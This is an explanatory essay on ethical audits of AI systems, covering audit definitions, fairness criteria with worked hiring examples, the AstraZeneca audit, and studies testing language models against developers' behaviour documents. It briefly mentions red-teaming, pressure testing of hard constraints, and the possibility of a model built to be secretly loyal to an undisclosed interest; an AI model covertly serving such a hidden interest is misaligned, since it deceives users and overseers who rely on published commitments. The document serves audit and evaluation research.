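# Ethical audits of AI systems: structure, independence and transparency

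## What an ethical audit is and three meanings of transparency

An ethical audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured examination of whether the system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated ethical principles such as fairness or privacy. The auditor reports the result to people who need to rely on it, such as a board of directors, a regulator, customers or the public. Companies have begun to undergo such audits voluntarily. Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, followed the drug company AstraZeneca for twelve months as it prepared for and underwent an audit by an outside auditor. Some laws now require audits. New York City bars employers from using automated tools in hiring and promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*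 (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that a 2026 Illinois law requires large developers of the most capable models to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety provisions.

People also use the word "audit" far more loosely. According to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021), almost any empirical study of an algorithm is now called an audit. It helps to start with the parts an audit needs.

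### The parts of an audit

Accountants have had the longest time to define an audit, and their definition applies well to AI systems. The ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, starts from three parties: a practitioner (the auditor), who gives a conclusion; a responsible party (the auditee), who answers for the thing under examination; and intended users, who rely on the report. At least one intended user must be someone other than the auditee. The auditor also needs a subject matter definite enough to measure, suitable criteria to measure it against, and enough evidence to support the conclusion.

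Suppose a recruitment firm uses a program to rank CVs and has publicly promised to treat men and women equally. The firm is the auditee, and last year's rankings are the subject matter. "Treat equally" is too vague to check, so the auditor needs a criterion, a statement precise enough for evidence to show whether the firm meets it. The auditor might borrow a rule of thumb from US employment practice and check whether women reach the shortlist at no less than four fifths of the rate for men. The evidence is the log of applications and shortlists. The firm's board and the employers who buy its services rely on the auditor's conclusion, which may be one sentence long.

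The users need not be outside the company. The ICAEW accepts an arrangement in which managers answer for the operations and the board relies on the report, since those are different people with different duties. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, similarly accept that the auditor may work for the same company as the engineers, provided that the two are adequately separate. They define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its purpose. Because of that purpose, their survey of the academic literature from 2018 to 2022 left out studies of fairness in the abstract and studies of models that the researchers had trained themselves for illustration, since nobody has to answer for a hypothetical model. They still counted 341 papers as audits or as commentary on auditing.

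An audit is ethics-based because of the kind of criterion it applies. Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, describe ethics-based auditing as a structured process that checks whether an entity's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. In his thesis, Mökander specifies that the behaviour may be past or present, and that the entity may be a process, an organisation or an automated system. He avoids the phrase "ethical audit" because it could mean an audit that someone carries out ethically. For example, an auditor who leaked applicants' medical records while testing a program for fairness would have done an ethics-based audit unethically. Other researchers do use "ethical audit" for the same practice, and the phrase is harmless once the ambiguity has been explained.

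Consistency with principles is a modest standard. If the recruitment firm had promised only to keep CVs confidential, it could pass an audit against that promise while its program turned away most women. Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that ethics-based auditing reveals the values a system already embodies and does not codify ethics. They also say it concerns what organisations ought to do beyond existing regulation. In practice, it is hard to separate from legal compliance. A bias audit under the New York City law tests for something that is both a legal duty and an ethical principle, and Mökander concedes that one procedure can serve several purposes.

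### Evaluations, red teams, impact assessments and certificates

Several other exercises resemble auditing, and Bogen (2025) warns in *Assessing AI* that people often use their names interchangeably and so expect things from an exercise that it cannot deliver. The recruitment firm illustrates the difference. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women applied last year, and the program shortlisted 1,500 of the men and 1,050 of the women. The program also marks down any CV with a gap of more than a year, and more women than men have such gaps. Each exercise would produce something different from these facts.

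| Exercise | What it asks | What the firm ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | How does the program behave? | A measurement: women reach the shortlist at 0.70 of the men's rate |
| Red-team exercise | How can a tester make it fail? | A demonstrated failure: a 14-month gap sends an otherwise identical CV to the bottom of the list |
| Impact assessment | Whom could it harm, and what should the firm do? | An account of likely harm to parents returning to work, with a plan to drop the gap penalty |
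| Certification | Does it qualify for the mark? | A refusal: no certificate |
| Audit | Did the firm meet the criterion in the period? | A reported conclusion: 0.70 is below the required 0.80, so it did not, with the evidence and its limits |

The categories overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation operating it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An assessment may involve either or both, and the paper treats an audit as a systematic, evidence-based kind of assessment. An audit will therefore usually contain evaluations, but it adds a criterion and a conclusion that somebody takes responsibility for. The criterion is needed to interpret the results, since the figure of 0.70 can't be judged good or bad until someone has said what the ratio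 should be.

Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs or expose weaknesses. Bogen points out that the term covers two jobs. Finding harms that nobody foresaw calls for a broad mix of people using the system freely in realistic conditions, while checking a particular safeguard calls for specialists, perhaps with fixed protocols. Both produce a list of failures, which does not show how often those failures happen to ordinary applicants. An auditor who wants to know whether the firm kept its promise over a year also needs the log.

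The confusion with impact assessments is partly about timing. Summarising an earlier attempt to define the terms, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes an algorithmic risk assessment, which looks for potential harms before launch, from an algorithmic impact evaluation, which studies effects on people afterwards. Both can cover harms that no stated criterion mentions. This helps when the firm's principles are thin, but the reader still doesn't learn whether the firm did what it said it would.

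In certification, a third party issues an official document attesting to a status. An audit can supply the grounds for a certificate, but a company may also audit itself for purely internal purposes without certifying anything. Several current policy proposals would make certification central. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes these proposals as envisaging "independent verification organisations" that certify models against specific claims or requirements. A certificate is easy to read because it records only that the holder passed. The audit report is where the margin and the tests used would appear, if they are published anywhere.

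### Two sources of the practice

The older source is financial auditing. "Audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and Mökander traces the term to Roman officials who examined accounts given orally. The modern profession grew out of the industrial revolution, when investors put their savings into large companies run by other people and had little means of checking how those people used the money. In 1844 the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which required directors to give investors audited financial statements, and associations of public accountants formed soon afterwards. Financial auditors check a sample of transactions rather than every one. Michael Power, in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, called auditing a ritual of verification whose main product is comfort.

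The other source is the field experiment, which was used to uncover discrimination. Vecchione and colleagues trace its history to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination that the law did not yet forbid. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies that sent people out to look for homes. Researchers matched these testers as closely as they could on everything except race, so that a difference in treatment would point to discrimination. Later researchers used written applications instead of testers. In the best-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent four résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, putting white-sounding names on some and Black-sounding names on other, similar ones. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to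 bring a call back.

In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms by sending in matched users, real or simulated, and comparing what the algorithm gives them. They noticed that this changed the audit's purpose. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across a market, and no single landlord mattered much, whereas a study of a search engine or a video site is meant to produce a finding about that one platform. In this respect the algorithm audit moved back towards the accountant's model, in which a named auditee can be held to account.

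Accountants and experimenters still audit in different ways. An accountant arranges a visit and reads the books, while an experimenter sees only how a landlord or employer responds to a test, and depends on them not knowing about the study. Mökander connects this difference to motive, since activist researchers tend to audit to expose an injustice and provoke a reaction, whereas professional firms audit to reassure. Someone who reads that a product "has been audited" may assume it was tested without the company's knowledge when the company actually hired the auditor.

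Today's audits fall into three types, depending on who examines the system and whether the auditee cooperates. In an internal audit, the auditee's own staff examine the system. In an external audit, a third party examines it with the auditee's cooperation, and in an outsider audit, a third party does so without that cooperation, as the housing testers did. The literature doesn't use these labels consistently. Birhane and colleagues classify audits by whether the auditor has a contract with the target, so they call a hired outside firm "internal". A recent form of external audit is the embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI hosted the first ones in 2026.

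### Three meanings of transparency

Discussions of AI audits call for transparency constantly, and they mean at least three things by it.

Transparency can be a principle that the auditor tests the system against. Mökander notes that published AI ethics guidelines tend to converge on five principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. Explicability, often called transparency, requires that the people affected by a decision can understand how the system reached it. An auditor can judge whether a system meets this requirement, just as with fairness.

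Transparency can also mean how open the auditee is with the auditor, which depends on the records and parts of the system it lets the auditor examine and test, and the people it lets the auditor question. "Access" is the clearer word for this. The auditor needs access to do the audit well, but the amount of access given doesn't show how the system treats people.

Transparency can also mean disclosure, which covers what the auditor and the auditee tell regulators, affected people and the public. Brundage and colleagues reserve "transparency" for information that a company makes fully public, but they note that others also apply it to private reports to a regulator, as in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under this broader usage, a company could be fully transparent without telling the public anything.

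The recruitment firm can have any one of the three without the others. Suppose its program is a short table of points, and every rejected applicant receives a note saying which points were missing. The decisions are easy to understand, but the firm refuses to show an auditor its logs and publishes no figures, so no applicant can discover that the rule turns away far more women than men. Now suppose the program is a large neural network whose rankings nobody at the firm can explain. The firm gives an auditor excellent access, including the model, the logs and interviews with the engineers, on condition that the report goes only to the board. Applicants learn neither how the program ranked them nor what the auditor found. Or the firm might keep auditors out, leave the network unexplained, and disclose its shortlisting rates for men and women on its website every month. Outsiders cannot check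 the figures, and an applicant who reads them still does not know why the program ranked her 400th.

A rule for airline reservation systems comes close to this last arrangement. Sandvig and colleagues recount how American Airlines ran SABRE, a system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines, and arranged the search results so that its own flights came up first. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board responded by requiring every such system to provide anyone who asked with its current ranking criteria, the weight of each one, and the specifications from which programmers built the algorithm. People could get this detailed information without going through an auditor, but it would not have told many travellers why a cheaper flight was further down the screen.

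Access and disclosure can conflict. Companies let auditors in partly because auditors promise confidentiality, and Mökander and Floridi say one benefit of ethics-based auditing is that it can confine sensitive information to an authorised third party. Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that public disclosure could never be enough for the most capable AI systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. This argument is sound, but it requires people to trust the auditor instead of the company. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter, but they also list a possible arrangement in which the public hears nothing about the review. Employers who buy the recruitment firm's services do not need to see applicants' CVs, but they cannot judge the auditor's conclusion without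 knowing which year's rankings the auditor checked, against what criterion, and who paid for the work.

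## Turning ethical principles into criteria an auditor can test

To make a principle such as "the system should be fair" testable, someone has to define fairness for the case, perhaps as giving applicants from two groups a similar chance of selection. They then need a measure, such as one group's selection rate divided by the other's, and a threshold, such as 0.80. They also have to decide which records to use, from which months and covering which applicants. The finding is usually a simple comparison of a number with the threshold, but it depends on all these choices.

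### Two fairness tests with opposite results

Suppose a company uses a program to decide whom to interview, and the program never selects anyone unqualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 80 | 30 |
| Selected applicants | 56 | 21 |
| Selected, as a share of all applicants | 28% | 21% |
| Selected, as a share of qualified applicants | 70% | 70% |

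The four-fifths rule compares the selection rates. Group B's rate is 0.75 of group A's, so the program fails. The equal opportunity test requires the program to select the same share of qualified applicants from each group. The program selects 70 per cent of them in both groups, so it passes.

The gap in selection rates comes from the groups' different shares of qualified applicants, not from a mistake. Because the program selects only qualified applicants, a group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are qualified multiplied by the share of those qualified applicants who are selected. That gives 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 for group A and 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for group B. As long as the program selects the same share of qualified applicants from both groups, the ratio of the selection rates stays at 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, however many people the company interviews. To get the ratio above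 0.80 without selecting fewer people from group A, the program would have to select 23 people from group B instead of 21. If the extra two are qualified, the program selects 77 per cent of group B's qualified applicants and 70 per cent of group A's, which fails a strict equal-opportunity test. If they are unqualified, the company interviews two people who can't do the job.

The company is responsible for different things under each test. The four-fifths rule counts a gap in selection rates whatever its cause, including differences in schooling that the company did not create. Equal opportunity excludes such causes, but an auditor who uses it has to accept the company's view of who is qualified. Suppose the company classed ten more people in group B as unqualified because of gaps in their CVs, although they could do the job. The program would then have selected 21 of 40 qualified people in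 group B, or 53 per cent, and would no longer pass the equal opportunity test.

The gap could also be due to chance. With groups this small, a program that favoured neither group would still produce a gap of at least seven percentage points, in either direction, about one time in five. An auditor who reports "0.75, fail" should also report this probability.

Someone who can answer for the choice between the two tests has to make it before seeing the evidence. An auditor or company that chose after seeing the figures above would be choosing the result. There are also many other tests to consider. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) cites a published list of more than 20 fairness metrics and notes that some definitions of fairness exclude one another. Where a law names a test, the legislature has already chosen. Otherwise the company has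 to choose, ideally after asking the people whom the program ranks. The choice isn't part of the auditor's conclusion, but the auditor should report who made it and what the main alternative would have shown, so that readers who reject the criterion can still trust the calculations.

### What makes a criterion auditable

The fullest account of how criteria work in practice comes from auditors who write them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", an independent outside evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a law or another normative framework. A system complies only if it meets every criterion. Each criterion must be precise and rest on evidence that the auditor can get. All six authors disclose that they work for a company that sells such audits.

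In their procedure, the auditor first learns what the system does through a questionnaire or interviews. The company then submits documents as evidence for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion before checking whether the evidence is true, for instance by watching staff rerun a calculation. The auditor publishes a report stating whether the system met each criterion and issues a certificate recording the outcome. In this version, the company does the testing and the auditor checks the work. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors who run their own tests may be too involved to judge those tests impartially, though they concede that direct testing may better protect against rubber-stamping.

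They illustrate the method with 14 criteria for the bias audits that New York City requires of hiring tools. Eight concern the comparison between groups. The company must define the tool and the dataset, say what counts as a positive outcome, identify the groups, disclose the ratios and calculate statistical significance. Each criterion has more detailed ones under it. For example, the company has to justify its choice of positive outcome, and the auditor judges whether interviews or job offers would have been more appropriate to count. It is sensible for the company to make the contested choices and the auditor to assess its reasons.

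The other six criteria cover governance and risk assessment. Someone at the company must be accountable for bias and have carried out their duties, and the company must have identified and evaluated the relevant risks. Lam and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that shows candidates page by page to recruiters, who mostly contact the people on the first page. An auditor who learns this from the risk assessment should ask whether the company's measure of selection accounts for this.

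The law explicitly requires only the statistical comparison, so the auditors added these six criteria. I don't think that was improper, because a ratio from carelessly chosen data is of little use.

It does mean that a private firm has partly decided what a public requirement demands.

A precise criterion isn't necessarily a good one. The criterion on ratios requires the company to disclose them but sets no minimum, so the company in the worked example would meet it by publishing its ratio of 0.75, and another company could meet it by publishing 0.40. An international standard for assurance work, cited by Lam and colleagues, lists five qualities of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. A duty to disclose a ratio is easy to understand and to check reliably, but it is incomplete as a test of fairness.

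### Where criteria come from

Criteria can come from public ethics guidelines, the law, professional standards or the auditee's own principles. Guidelines have the widest support but give the auditor the least detail to test against. Mökander and Floridi warn that the guidelines' apparent consensus hides political disagreement about what fairness and justice mean. A guideline that calls for justice doesn't help the hiring company choose between the four-fifths rule and equal opportunity.

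Law settles some of these choices with an authority that no company or auditor has, and it applies even to companies that would never volunteer for an audit. But many systems and harms fall outside any specific AI rule. Legal requirements are also hard to draft. Lam and colleagues observe that overly restrictive requirements turn the audit into a checklist, while very broad ones are too easy to pass.

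Many legal duties also fall on the firm and can't be tested by questioning its software. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 rules from eleven documents and had three language models judge whether an AI assistant could obey or break each rule in a single response or action. By majority vote, 68.0 per cent of the rules in AI developers' own behaviour documents met this test, compared with 32.3 per cent for laws on AI transparency, 25.4 per cent for financial conduct rules and 16.0 per cent for analytical guidance. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act shows why the legal figures are low. It requires the provider to design the system so that people know they are talking to an AI, which makes the duty the provider's and not the system's. An auditor can still test that duty by examining design records instead of the model's responses.

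Professional standards tell auditors how to gather evidence and reach an opinion, and they let readers compare one audit with another. Financial auditors have had such standards for decades. In 2024, Lam and colleagues found that independent bodies had written criteria for AI audits but that industry had not widely adopted them. They also worry that companies will shape the standards to suit themselves.

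The audited company's own principles can fit its business closely, and once it has published them, it can't easily call them unreasonable. But it can also word them so loosely that no audit could find them broken. A careful auditor will combine the sources, using the law as a minimum, a professional standard for method, and the company's principles for criteria that go beyond the law. None of the four sources guarantees a say to the people the system affects. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), a study based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that ethics audits tend to lack robust stakeholder involvement.

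### Whether consistency is enough

If a company writes the principles, does checking the company against them deserve the name of an ethical audit? The argument that it does has three premises:

1. An audit is ethical in kind when its criteria come from moral principles or norms.
2. A company's published principles, such as a promise to treat applicants fairly, are moral principles.
3. An auditor can gather evidence of whether the company has acted consistently with them.

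It follows that an audit of a company against its own principles is an ethical audit.

The objection is that such an audit measures consistency rather than rightness, because the second premise is ambiguous. "Moral principles" can mean principles about moral matters or principles that are morally correct. The premise is true in the first sense, but then the conclusion describes only the audit's subject. The second sense would support a stronger conclusion, but it often makes the premise false. For example, a lender might promise to treat everyone with ten years of credit history identically, and keep that promise perfectly while turning away nearly all young people and recent immigrants.

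Defenders of ethics-based auditing largely accept this but say the practice has a different purpose. Mökander and Floridi see metrics as a way to start ethical deliberation, inform design choices and make a system's values visible. They write that deciding whether a system is "ethical" is not the main purpose of metrics. An audit of the lender would show that the ten-year rule decides most refusals, and people could then challenge the rule.

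The reply is a good defence of the practice, provided that someone able to object hears the result. Consistency also has some moral value of its own, because people rely on public promises. But the reply supports only a qualified verdict, so an auditor could defend the conclusion "consistent with the lender's 2025 lending principles" but not "ethical".

### The AstraZeneca audit

In November 2020, AstraZeneca's board published principles stating that the company's use of data and AI should be private and secure; explainable and transparent; fair; accountable; and human-centric and socially beneficial. The audit took place in the last quarter of 2021. Over 12 months, Mökander and Floridi joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for an hour or two each. They studied how the company fitted an audit into its existing structures and what obstacles it faced, but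 did not try to measure whether the audit changed how any AI system behaved. The paper discloses that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship.

The outside auditor, a large professional services firm, reviewed the company's overall governance of AI and looked in depth at selected projects. It relied on interviews and sample documents, and did not test any models or inspect code or datasets. This surprised some staff. "We are only talking about basic assumptions and the completeness of our documentation," said one, who could not see what this had to do with AI. The audit still took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. Roughly four full-time staff had already spent 2020 and 2021 putting the principles into practice.

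AstraZeneca had difficulty deciding what the principles applied to. Internal auditors feared that a narrow definition of AI would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared new paperwork for methods they had used for years. The company stopped trying to define AI and listed examples instead. The principles covered an automated test that helped assign patients to the arms of a clinical trial, but not a standard statistical test used during data analysis. This approach was practical, but it did not produce a complete inventory of the company's AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to point them to relevant projects.

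AstraZeneca's business areas run independently and understood risk differently. Research staff tended to think of patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts, which made it hard to apply one risk-based standard to both. At the time of the audit, some parts of the company had not heard of the document explaining the principles. The principles also call for inclusive datasets, but when the auditors asked about the training data for one system, an employee replied that the outside partner held it and had not shared it. Mökander and Floridi recommend adding ethical criteria to the purchasing process, so that a company doesn't send its most sensitive projects to outside partners.

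AstraZeneca's criteria were imprecise. The company had broken each principle into shorter statements, and under fairness it promised to "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets" and to treat people fairly and equitably. The second statement repeats the principle, and neither contains a measure or threshold. The auditors mostly asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair. One auditor said follow-up questions produced the richest information, and Mökander and Floridi prefer this approach to a checklist, which can become box-ticking. They are probably right for a company in its first year of trying. But an open conversation gives an outsider little to rely on, and Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that a process audit cannot verify claims about the effects that self-learning systems have over time.

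### Testing language models against their developers' documents

Language models allow a different kind of audit, in which testers send a model thousands of prompts and compare the replies with a document in which the developer describes how the model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. According to LawAI, the developers' employees write most of the text, with some outside consultation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) listed no detailed specification for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

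Some parts of these documents are easier to test than others. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) distinguishes giving a model clear rules from cultivating good judgment it can apply in context. A tester can check directly whether a model follows a rule, but assessing its judgment requires a scale and someone to apply it. *From Constitutions to Control* shows one way to provide such a scale.

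For a 2026 paper, researchers had a Claude model divide the constitution into 329 items, each with a definition, a scoring scale, grading guidance and the passage it came from.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic audit of this kind. The researchers took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had a language model write test prompts, keeping 20 for each statement. They gave the 2,360 prompts to 16 models from six developers, and language models judged whether each reply complied. The headline figures come from using a developer's own model both to answer and to judge, since a developer's model should at least satisfy that developer's document in its own judgment. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. These scores do not show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that would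 draw out both good and bad replies. The Google score is also weak evidence of whether the company keeps its promises. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether the rules tested, which Google DeepMind wrote for an earlier system called Sparrow, still apply to its models.

A result from Ahmed and colleagues shows that a model can fail a criterion while arguably doing the right thing. Under OpenAI's document, models were supposed to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to offer a disclaimer and give only generic advice. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them as non-compliant. As in the earlier lender example, being consistent was not the same as being right. An auditor who reported only the score would have made the models look unwilling to help in a life-threatening emergency.

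Sometimes two principles conflict and no reply can satisfy both. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph for the board promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs. They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five failed together in 1.1 per cent of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1 per cent of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. Zhang and colleagues take such shared failures as a sign of problems in the document. The three models acting as judges agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

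Disagreement between models is indirect evidence, though, since it may come from differences in training. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) examined the text itself, extracting 405 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. It compared only rules of equal rank, because the document already states that higher-ranking rules override lower ones. A language model could report a conflict only if it described a concrete situation, explained why both rules applied, and showed that nothing in the surrounding text resolved it. The model reported 13 conflicts, and human reviewers confirmed five. In one of the five, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", which software will then process. Under one rule the model should add no comment, and under another it should point out false premises.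 An auditor could mark either reply as a failure, so it makes sense to check the criteria for conflicts before testing a model against them. OpenAI responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions.

OpenAI also tests its own models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. A grading model scores each reply from 1 to 7, and OpenAI counts only a 6 or 7 as compliant. The older GPT-4o complied on 72 per cent of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 per cent, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, on 87 per cent. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they haven't weighted the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts are also simple, everyday requests with no attempt to trick the model.

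Rhodes and Singer got a much harsher result for GPT-4o, which failed 70.7 per cent of the hard constraints they tested from the Model Spec. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI counted prompts across the whole document, while Rhodes and Singer counted strict rules and put pressure on the model to break them. They also left out rules they could not test without asking for prohibited content, which are the ones models obey most reliably. Changing the judge left the ranking of the models the same but moved one model's overall score by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a pass mark of 0.80, a swing that large could turn a pass into a fail, so these tests are more useful for ranking models than for certifying them.

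Anthropic's test of its own models raises a similar problem, because its scores are useful for comparing models but an audit would need a pass mark fixed in advance. *Constitutional Adherence*, a third party's summary, describes an investigator model that creates scenarios from 40 areas of the constitution, chosen because the guidance there differs from what a generic well-behaved model would do. Each transcript gets a score from -3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scores particularly high on adherence.

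The documents also keep changing. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from OpenAI, describes substantial revisions since the first version in 2024, and Guo and Wolfe note that some older models predate the current text. To check whether a developer kept its word, an auditor should use the version in force when the developer offered the model. The latest version is the right one for judging whether the model is acceptable today.

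Publishing the scores could make the documents worse. Chan warns that developers under pressure to show high adherence might word their commitments more vaguely or drop the difficult ones. A developer is also unlikely to publish an intention the public would object to, such as to make a model secretly loyal to someone. A model could therefore follow every line of its published document and still have been built to serve an interest the document leaves out.

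## What is examined: the process, the model, its uses or the whole company

AstraZeneca's auditors relied on documents and interviews, while Ahmed and colleagues looked only at models' replies. Each method would have missed most of the faults that the other could find.

An auditor can examine the process by which a company builds a system, the model, one application of the model, or the whole company. The model is the trained program, and an application is a product that someone builds with it. Suppose the recruitment firm now ranks CVs with a language model rented from a developer. Auditors might find a different problem at each of these four levels.

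| What the auditor examines | Typical evidence | A problem this could reveal | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's process | Design records, data documentation, interviews | Nobody checked where the training data came from | Whether the finished model is biased |
| The model | Replies to test prompts | It invents a qualification in one CV summary out of fifty | What recruiters do with the summaries |
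| The firm's application | Applications, rankings and shortlists | Women reach the shortlist at 0.70 of the men's rate | Whether other customers' tools have the same fault |
| The whole developer | All its systems, its security and its decision-making | Staff use an unreleased model with few safeguards | Whether this firm's tool is fair |

### The internal audit procedure of 2020

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a procedure for companies to audit their own products before launch, and later designs build on it. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. They observed that outside auditors tend to arrive after launch, when a product may already have hurt people, and often can only query the finished system. A company's own audit team can inspect training data and earlier versions, and can recommend abandoning the product. The paper described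 the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

Much of the procedure comes from other industries. Aerospace engineers use a failure modes and effects analysis, a systematic list of the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. Makers of medical devices must keep a design history file showing how they developed and checked each product. Raji and colleagues apply both to AI. They illustrate the procedure's five stages with two invented projects, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

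The audit begins with scoping, when the auditors establish what the product is for and which principles apply to it. The product team supplies a requirements document and its ethical objectives. The auditors then review the ethics of the intended use, drawing on independent experts and marginalised groups. They also assess the product's social impact, including how severe the harm could be. A photo booth that misses smiles will mostly annoy customers, whereas a screening tool that misjudges a family could leave a child in danger or separate the family needlessly.

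In the next stage, mapping, the auditors work out who built what. They produce a map of the people involved, a contact list, diagrams of the development process and the engineering system, and a report on interviews with staff. The interviews help because engineers who each make sensible decisions can still produce a bad system together. The auditors also review the product's history and start the failure analysis. For the photo booth, they would note that it may exclude some autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

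In the artifact collection stage, the auditors use a checklist to gather the records the engineers should have kept. These include a model card, which describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes a dataset's source and contents. The photo booth's datasheet shows that 77.8 per cent of the people in the training photographs were 45 or younger. If a record is missing, the auditors may be able to make the product team write it.

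The auditors do most of the hands-on work in the testing stage, when they try to make the system fail in the ways they have predicted. For example, they might give the screening tool a range of family profiles to see whether it has learned to associate race or poverty with abuse. They produce test results and a chart that rates each ethical risk as high, middle or low, according to its likelihood and severity.

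During reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles they started from. They finish the failure analysis, agree a plan with the engineers for reducing the risks, assemble the design history file and write a summary report. The photo booth could go ahead once the engineers retrained it on more varied faces and left the smile trigger off until a customer chose to use it. The company might delay or cancel the screening tool.

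Because both projects are invented, they show how the documents fit together but not whether the procedure prevents harm. Raji and colleagues also leave the company to decide which products need a full audit and how similar a system's performance must be across groups to be acceptable. A company could therefore complete all five stages without setting a pass mark.

### Three layers for language models

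The 2020 procedure assumes a product with a known purpose. A language model has no single purpose, since one company trains it and many others adapt it to write code, answer patients' questions or rank CVs. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes that outside auditors carry out three linked audits with the companies' cooperation.

A governance audit examines the developer. The auditor reviews how the developer manages risk, records how it designed, trained and tested the model, and maps who is responsible for what. Mökander and colleagues illustrate why responsibility matters with commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. Researchers found that the programs were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and the suppliers quickly improved them once the findings were public. The suppliers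 could evidently have fixed the problem earlier if someone had been looking for it. But even a developer with an excellent process can't anticipate everything that will happen once people start using a model.

A model audit takes place after initial training and before release. Because the auditor doesn't yet know how people will use the model, Mökander and colleagues suggest testing qualities that are ethically relevant, likely to carry over into applications, and measurable with existing methods. Their examples are performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, information security and truthfulness. To check information security, an auditor can measure how far the model has memorised rare passages from its training data, which might include personal details. For truthfulness, they describe a test of 817 questions across 38 subjects, but warn that a good score doesn't guarantee truthful answers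 in a specialised field. They also think auditors can learn little about unjust discrimination from a model audit, because that depends on the setting and local law.

An application audit examines a product built on the model and has two parts. In the functionality audit, the auditor checks whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical, and whether it fits the uses the model's developer intended. In the impact audit, the auditor studies how the product affects its users, other groups and the environment, regardless of its purpose. The impact audit begins before launch, with trials or plausible scenarios, and continues afterwards.

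The results of each audit feed the others. For the recruitment firm's tool, the sequence might go like this:

1. The governance audit confirms that the developer forbids customers from rejecting job applicants without human review.
2. The model audit finds that the model often misreads CVs by people writing in a second language, and the developer adds this to the model card.
3. The application audit checks whether the firm has followed the rule and allowed for the weakness. Its logs show that recruiters accept nearly every ranking without opening the CVs.
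4. The developer receives this finding and revises the model and its documentation.
5. The next governance audit checks that the developer has a working procedure for acting on such reports.

Information can easily fail to pass from one audit to the next. Mökander and colleagues expect governance reports to stay mostly private, with selected evidence going to regulators and to companies that build applications. They also note that different organisations may perform the three audits, because each needs different skills. If the developer doesn't disclose the problem with second-language CVs, the firm's auditor may not know to look for it.

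People are usually harmed by a particular use of a model, but auditing only the uses is not enough. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) calls the choice between auditing uses and auditing earlier stages a false dichotomy, because some risks, such as those that come from the choice of training data, are best managed earlier. Without an audit of the developer, each customer's auditor would have to discover the same flaw in the training data separately, and no customer could correct it at the source.

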